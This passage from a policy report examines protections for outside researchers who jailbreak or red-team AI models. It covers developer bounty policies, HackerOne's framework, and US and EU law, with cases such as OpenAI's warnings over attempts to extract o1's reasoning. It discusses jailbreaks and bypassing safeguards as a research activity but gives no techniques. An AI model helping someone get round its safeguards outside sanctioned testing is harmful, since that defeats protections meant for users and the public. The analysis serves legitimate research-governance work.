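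A developer that still has concerns after those checks may suspend the account, but it must give the reason to the researcher's institution or supervisor. The researcher can then appeal, ideally to someone independent of the company, who would decide under published criteria and within a fixed time. Longpre and colleagues suggest a limit of 30 days.

OpenAI's current appeals process has no such deadline, and users don't know whether a research purpose counts in their favour. Registration would address the second problem because the reviewer could compare the prompts with a plan written before anyone complained. Thirty days is still long enough to ruin many experiments. The developer would also learn from the registration what a researcher planned to test, and could change the model or treat her account differently before she began.

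People with no institutional affiliation would gain the least. Longpre and colleagues list no affiliation for Southen, so he would have failed the first check in their appendix unless a nonprofit had agreed to vouch for him.

### Attackers who claim to be researchers

Developers may object that attackers will claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection under a safe harbour depends on people's conduct, whatever they call themselves. Someone who uses a model to write malware and then sells it has broken the rules, and claiming to be a researcher won't change that when somebody reviews the evidence afterwards. The paper adapts this argument from Abdo and colleagues' 2022 proposal for protecting social media researchers.

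The argument works well for lawsuits, which come after the event and give a court time to look at what happened. It works less well for account enforcement, because an attacker may already have the instructions he wanted by the time a reviewer rejects his excuse, and he may not care about losing the account.

Registration reduces this problem. In the earlier invented example, about 1,020 accounts had ten or more flags, of which 800 belonged to attackers and 170 to red teamers. Suppose 120 of the red teamers and ten of the attackers had registered through a university. The developer would have to examine those 130 accounts by hand and could treat the other 890 as it does now. Fifty unregistered red teamers would still be at risk, and the ten registered attackers would gain some time.

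Ten may be too low. Attackers would try harder to register once registration was worth something, and Anthropic already has trouble with fraudulent educational accounts.

A developer could also protect a researcher's account while keeping the model's filters on. It would still block answers about nerve agents, for example, but would promise not to ban a registered researcher for asking. This would be enough for many jailbreak studies, in which a blocked answer is a result. Someone who needs the unfiltered model would still have to apply for vetted access. But a dishonest applicant would get more attempts to get past the filters before the developer removed him.

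Longpre and colleagues believe the benefits outweigh any extra misuse, but acknowledge that this needs more evidence. A developer could provide some by running a small programme and publishing how many registered accounts it later found to be malicious.

### What developers have adopted

OpenAI saw an early draft of the proposal and, before it was published, extended its legal safe harbour for security research to include "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" in late January 2024. Longpre and colleagues judged this the closest any of the seven developers they compared had come to a full legal safe harbour, though they found it unclear which activities were covered. They also emailed OpenAI to ask about research exemptions from its usage policy and got no answer.

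About eight months later, OpenAI sent Figueroa one of the o1 warnings anyway. He may not have counted as an academic, and OpenAI didn't sue him, so it didn't necessarily break its promise. But the legal safe harbour evidently didn't stop OpenAI from threatening to cut off access for people who tested its models.

OpenAI made a similar promise in its security bug bounty policy as it stood in November 2025. The policy offers safe harbour for "model issues research" that follows its rules, though OpenAI doesn't pay for jailbreaks under it and asks people to report them on a separate form. The policy also authorises testing that complies with it and takes precedence over conflicting agreements.

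A researcher could argue that this overrides the ban on "unsolicited safety testing" in OpenAI's usage policy. That argument is risky because OpenAI rewrote the usage policy in October 2026 and might say the newer document applies. She would also have to keep her findings confidential until OpenAI's security team authorised their release, which it aims to do within 90 days.

OpenAI based the bounty policy on disclose.io, a free template for such promises. The template's standard clause covers legal claims and waives conflicting terms to a limited extent, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone's account will stay open. A waiver could still help indirectly, because a researcher doesn't breach the terms if OpenAI has exempted her work from them. But OpenAI can also close an individual's account because her use could cause risk or harm, and the waiver may not affect that.

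In *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program*, OpenAI (2026) invites reports of model outputs that reveal proprietary information about reasoning. It offers to reward a discovery much like the one o1 users received warnings for seeking. Since November, its usage policy has also banned bypassing safeguards to extract protected reasoning. A researcher would need to know which rule applied before she started looking, and the bounty announcement includes no safe harbour.

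Jailbreaks are outside that programme too, although OpenAI sometimes runs private campaigns for them. In its biology campaign, OpenAI selects the participants and gives them permission to attack the safeguards. They have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which may prevent them from telling anyone else what they found.

Anthropic offers narrower protection. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks by email, but the policy's safe harbour doesn't cover the work that produces them. Even for the security research the policy does cover, Anthropic promises only not to take legal action, and it alone decides whether the researcher made a good-faith effort.

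Anthropic kept all three limits in its public bug bounty policy of 7 May 2026. Its separate programme rewards people who find universal jailbreaks, techniques that work for almost any forbidden request. Someone who emails Anthropic an ordinary jailbreak has done what the company asked, but she has no written assurance that she will keep her account.

However, the same bounty policy sets a useful precedent by requiring security testers to open their accounts with a special email address and attach their username to every request, so that Anthropic can tell their traffic from an attacker's. Anthropic could offer the same arrangement to people who test its models for deception. The username wouldn't spoil their tests as long as Anthropic kept it out of the text the model receives.

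A bug bounty can pay a researcher for finding a flaw without protecting her account while she looks for it. In Longpre and colleagues' 2024 comparison, Google had a bounty but no safe harbour. In October 2025 Google set up a separate bounty for flaws in its AI products, which, like OpenAI's, excluded jailbreaks.

By March 2024 Cohere, a smaller developer, directly allowed "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks" in its usage policy. Researchers had to report any forbidden output immediately and could use it only to document the attack responsibly. A researcher who met those conditions hadn't broken the rules, so she didn't need an exemption from them.

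Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testing. Its comparison of developers comes from Longpre and colleagues, so it isn't independent confirmation. In their later policies, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises to keep a good-faith tester's account open, which is consistent with the finding.

### HackerOne's standard promise

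HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January 2026. It is a standard promise that HackerOne's customers can adopt. HackerOne already offered a similar promise for ordinary security research, which it turns on by default for new programmes, but companies have to opt in to the AI version.

A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* makes three commitments. It exempts good-faith AI research from conflicting terms "on a limited basis". It won't sue the researcher or report her to anyone for the research, even if she bypassed technical safeguards. And if a third party sues her, it will say on request that she acted in good faith.

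HackerOne's statement covers tests of a model's behaviour, including attempts to get past its safeguards, so it fits AI safety research much better than Anthropic's policy does. It also gives a company less room to change its mind. HackerOne tells adopters that they shouldn't decide unilaterally what counts as good faith, and that they can't withdraw the protection retroactively. If a company and a researcher disagree, HackerOne refers them to common best practices but doesn't provide anyone independent to settle the dispute.

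HackerOne's statement doesn't mention accounts, so it doesn't directly restrict suspensions. As with OpenAI's waiver, a researcher could argue that work exempt from the terms can't be a reason to close her account. That argument would be stronger if HackerOne added a sentence about accounts, as Longpre and colleagues did in their draft two years earlier.

The statement also covers only research on systems the company owns or controls, and only if the researcher reports it to the company while the company's programme is active. An academic who publishes without reporting first would not be covered. Someone who uses a model through a reseller might not be covered either, because the developer's promise doesn't bind the reseller.

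HackerOne (2026) named no adopters when it announced the framework. It listed Anthropic among its customers, but the AI safe harbour field in Anthropic's HackerOne entry was blank in May 2026, which suggests that Anthropic hadn't adopted the framework. Anthropic (2026) had adopted HackerOne's older framework for security research in a disclosure programme that is now closed, and the AI field was blank there too. OpenAI runs its security bounty through a competitor, Bugcrowd. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI answered CyberScoop's request for comment for its article *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

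### American law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, America's main anti-hacking law, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. Companies can also sue under it. Researchers have worried that breaking a website's terms might count as exceeding authorised access.

Courts have since reduced that risk. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court found that researchers would not break the act by creating fictitious accounts on job websites to test for discrimination, even if this violated the sites' terms. A year later, the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* that people who are allowed to access information don't exceed authorised access merely by using it for an improper purpose. A researcher who sends jailbreak prompts from her own account therefore has a good argument that she isn't hacking, though Longpre and colleagues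 caution that attacks on AI models raise complicated legal questions.

After a ban, the act gives a researcher no right to her old account and may make it riskier to open a new one. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company had broken the act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and tried to block it. A researcher who opens a new account after a ban to finish testing, as Southen did, could face a similar claim.

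In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy applies only to federal criminal charges, so it doesn't stop a company from suing or closing an account, and a later administration can withdraw it. It may also leave out much AI research. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". A test that makes a chatbot lie to a customer, for example, may not involve a security flaw. HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI before it wrote its own framework.

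Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act raises a separate problem because it bans circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and one already covers security research. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another to cover research into bias in generative AI. Supporters wanted it to cover AI safety more broadly, and the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee urged the office to protect such work.

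The government refused the exemption in October 2024. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, accepted that the research was important but concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control over their own online platforms, not from Section 1201, so an exemption wouldn't solve them. She suggested that Congress and other agencies might be better placed to act.

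Even a generous exemption would only have protected researchers from copyright claims, and OpenAI could still have closed their accounts. In refusing the exemption, the Register in effect found that copyright law couldn't remove the leverage that comes with a closed model.

These laws still affect how freely people test. Longpre and colleagues note that when OpenAI tried to get a lawsuit by the New York Times dismissed, it accused the newspaper of hacking for testing whether its models reproduced Times articles. A graduate student who read about this might well want a promise that OpenAI wouldn't sue her.

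But none of the three measures gives anyone a right to keep an account. An American researcher's claim to her account rests mainly on her contract, which gives the developer wide discretion to end her access. Congress could change this. Klyman and colleagues point out that Congress already encourages companies to protect security researchers but hasn't yet done the same for AI safety researchers.

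### European law

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to a technical safe harbour. Independent experts wrote the code for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed while Meta refused.

The code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, which the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. Signatories generally commit to having qualified outside evaluators test such a model before its release. They can skip this if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they search for suitable evaluators and find none.

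Under Measure 3.5, developers commit to giving an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a released model's most capable version, its chains of thought (if available), and the version with the fewest safeguards. They don't have to do this for a model that is about as safe as one already assessed.

Signatories also promise no legal or technical retaliation against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing the results. The code doesn't define technical retaliation, but closing an account would be an obvious example. Because the promise covers both testing and publication, an evaluator wouldn't have to prove which one led to a suspension. This helps considerably, since outsiders have rarely been able to establish a developer's motive.

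Evaluators must meet conditions much like those Longpre and colleagues proposed. They must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, but the developer can't normally delay publication for more than 30 business days, which is much shorter than 90 days.

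The promise seems to protect only evaluators whom the developer has admitted under its own published criteria. An academic who buys an ordinary account and starts testing probably doesn't qualify. The promise also concerns large-scale dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI, so it could cover a study of deception but not Southen's work on copied films. Because developers make the commitment to the EU's regulators, a suspended evaluator could complain to those regulators but would have trouble enforcing the code herself in court.

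The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, gives users more concrete rights. Under Article 17, a hosting service that suspends an account because of what the user posted or stored must tell the user which facts it relied on, which rule the user broke and whether software made the decision. Under Article 20, an online platform must give the user at least six months to complain, free of charge, and can't leave the decision on that complaint entirely to software. Article 21 also lets the user take the dispute to an outside body, though its decisions don't bind either side.

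It is unclear how much of this applies to AI accounts, because EU lawmakers adopted the act shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A hosting service stores information at the user's request. ChatGPT saves conversations and uploaded files, so there is a reasonable case that it counts as one, at least in part. The case is weaker for an API that mainly generates answers and sends them back.

Article 20 is harder to apply because it covers only services that also distribute users' information to the public. Midjourney's public gallery and ChatGPT's directory of user-made chatbots might qualify, but a private conversation about a jailbreak would not.

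Classifying ChatGPT as a search engine wouldn't settle the matter either. The largest search engines have extra duties under the act, including giving certain researchers access to data, but Articles 17 and 20 don't apply to search engines as such. Access to a company's data is also different from permission to send its model large numbers of hostile prompts.

If Article 17 did apply, log4j's notice would have been inadequate for a European user, because "Cyber Abuse" names a category but gives no facts. OpenAI would have had to explain what it had found. It could still have kept the account closed if the explanation was sound, since the act regulates how companies restrict accounts but lets them set many of their own rules.

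Since August 2026 the AI Act has also let the European Commission inspect powerful models itself. Under Article 92, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and it can demand access through an API or even to the source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine, so the appointed experts, unlike other outside researchers, don't depend on its goodwill. An outside researcher could alert the Commission to a problem, but she couldn't use Article 92 to get her own account back.

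California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but doesn't require them to give any evaluator access. Its whistleblower protections cover employees, so they don't help an outsider who finds a flaw through an ordinary account.

### Applying the remedies to the four cases

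A technical safe harbour would have helped most with the o1 warnings. Figueroa could have registered his jailbreaks in advance, and OpenAI could have checked what its filter flagged against his plan before threatening his access. Goodside needed a filter that took account of context, and would have been less likely to benefit from a safe harbour because researchers are unlikely to register a study before typing one phrase into a chatbot.

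An independent appeal could have required Midjourney to explain its bans and restore Southen's account. But he would have needed someone to vouch for him and might have had to delay his posts. A company that wanted to silence him would also have had little reason to adopt a voluntary safe harbour.

When OpenAI mistakenly removed users' access to Daybreak Blue, its support staff did not have the power to correct the mistake. Longpre and colleagues' draft would have required OpenAI to reinstate researchers it had wrongly penalised, but this would have applied here only if someone first decided that losing a special tier counted as a penalty.

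Fable 5 is the hardest case for these proposals because a researcher can't appeal against a hidden safeguard. She needs the developer to promise to disclose any deliberate change to the model she is testing. Longpre and colleagues didn't include such a promise in their draft.

The table treats each remedy as if the developer had adopted it, or the law had applied, at the time.

| Case | Legal safe harbour | Technical safe harbour | US law | EU law | What would have changed the outcome |
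|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 warnings, 2024 | No: OpenAI already had one and sent warnings anyway | Probably, for registered red teamers | No | The code would have given selected evaluators access to the reasoning, if available | Registration, and a filter that considered context |
| Midjourney bans of Southen, from 2023 | No: it wouldn't have kept his account open | Possibly, if someone had vouched for him and he had followed the disclosure rules | No | Possibly a right to reasons and a complaint, but only for a user in the EU | An independent appeal with power to restore the account |
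| Daybreak Blue lockout, 2026 | No | Yes, if it covered special tiers as well as whole accounts | No | Doubtful: OpenAI blamed a technical fault, not anything users had posted | A reviewer who could restore approvals |
| Fable 5's hidden safeguard, 2026 | No | No, unless it also banned undisclosed changes to the model | No | The code might have given selected evaluators the full model | A duty to tell users about deliberate weakening |
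| Fable 5's shutdown by government order, 2026 | No | No | No: the US government gave the order | No | A research exemption in the order itself |
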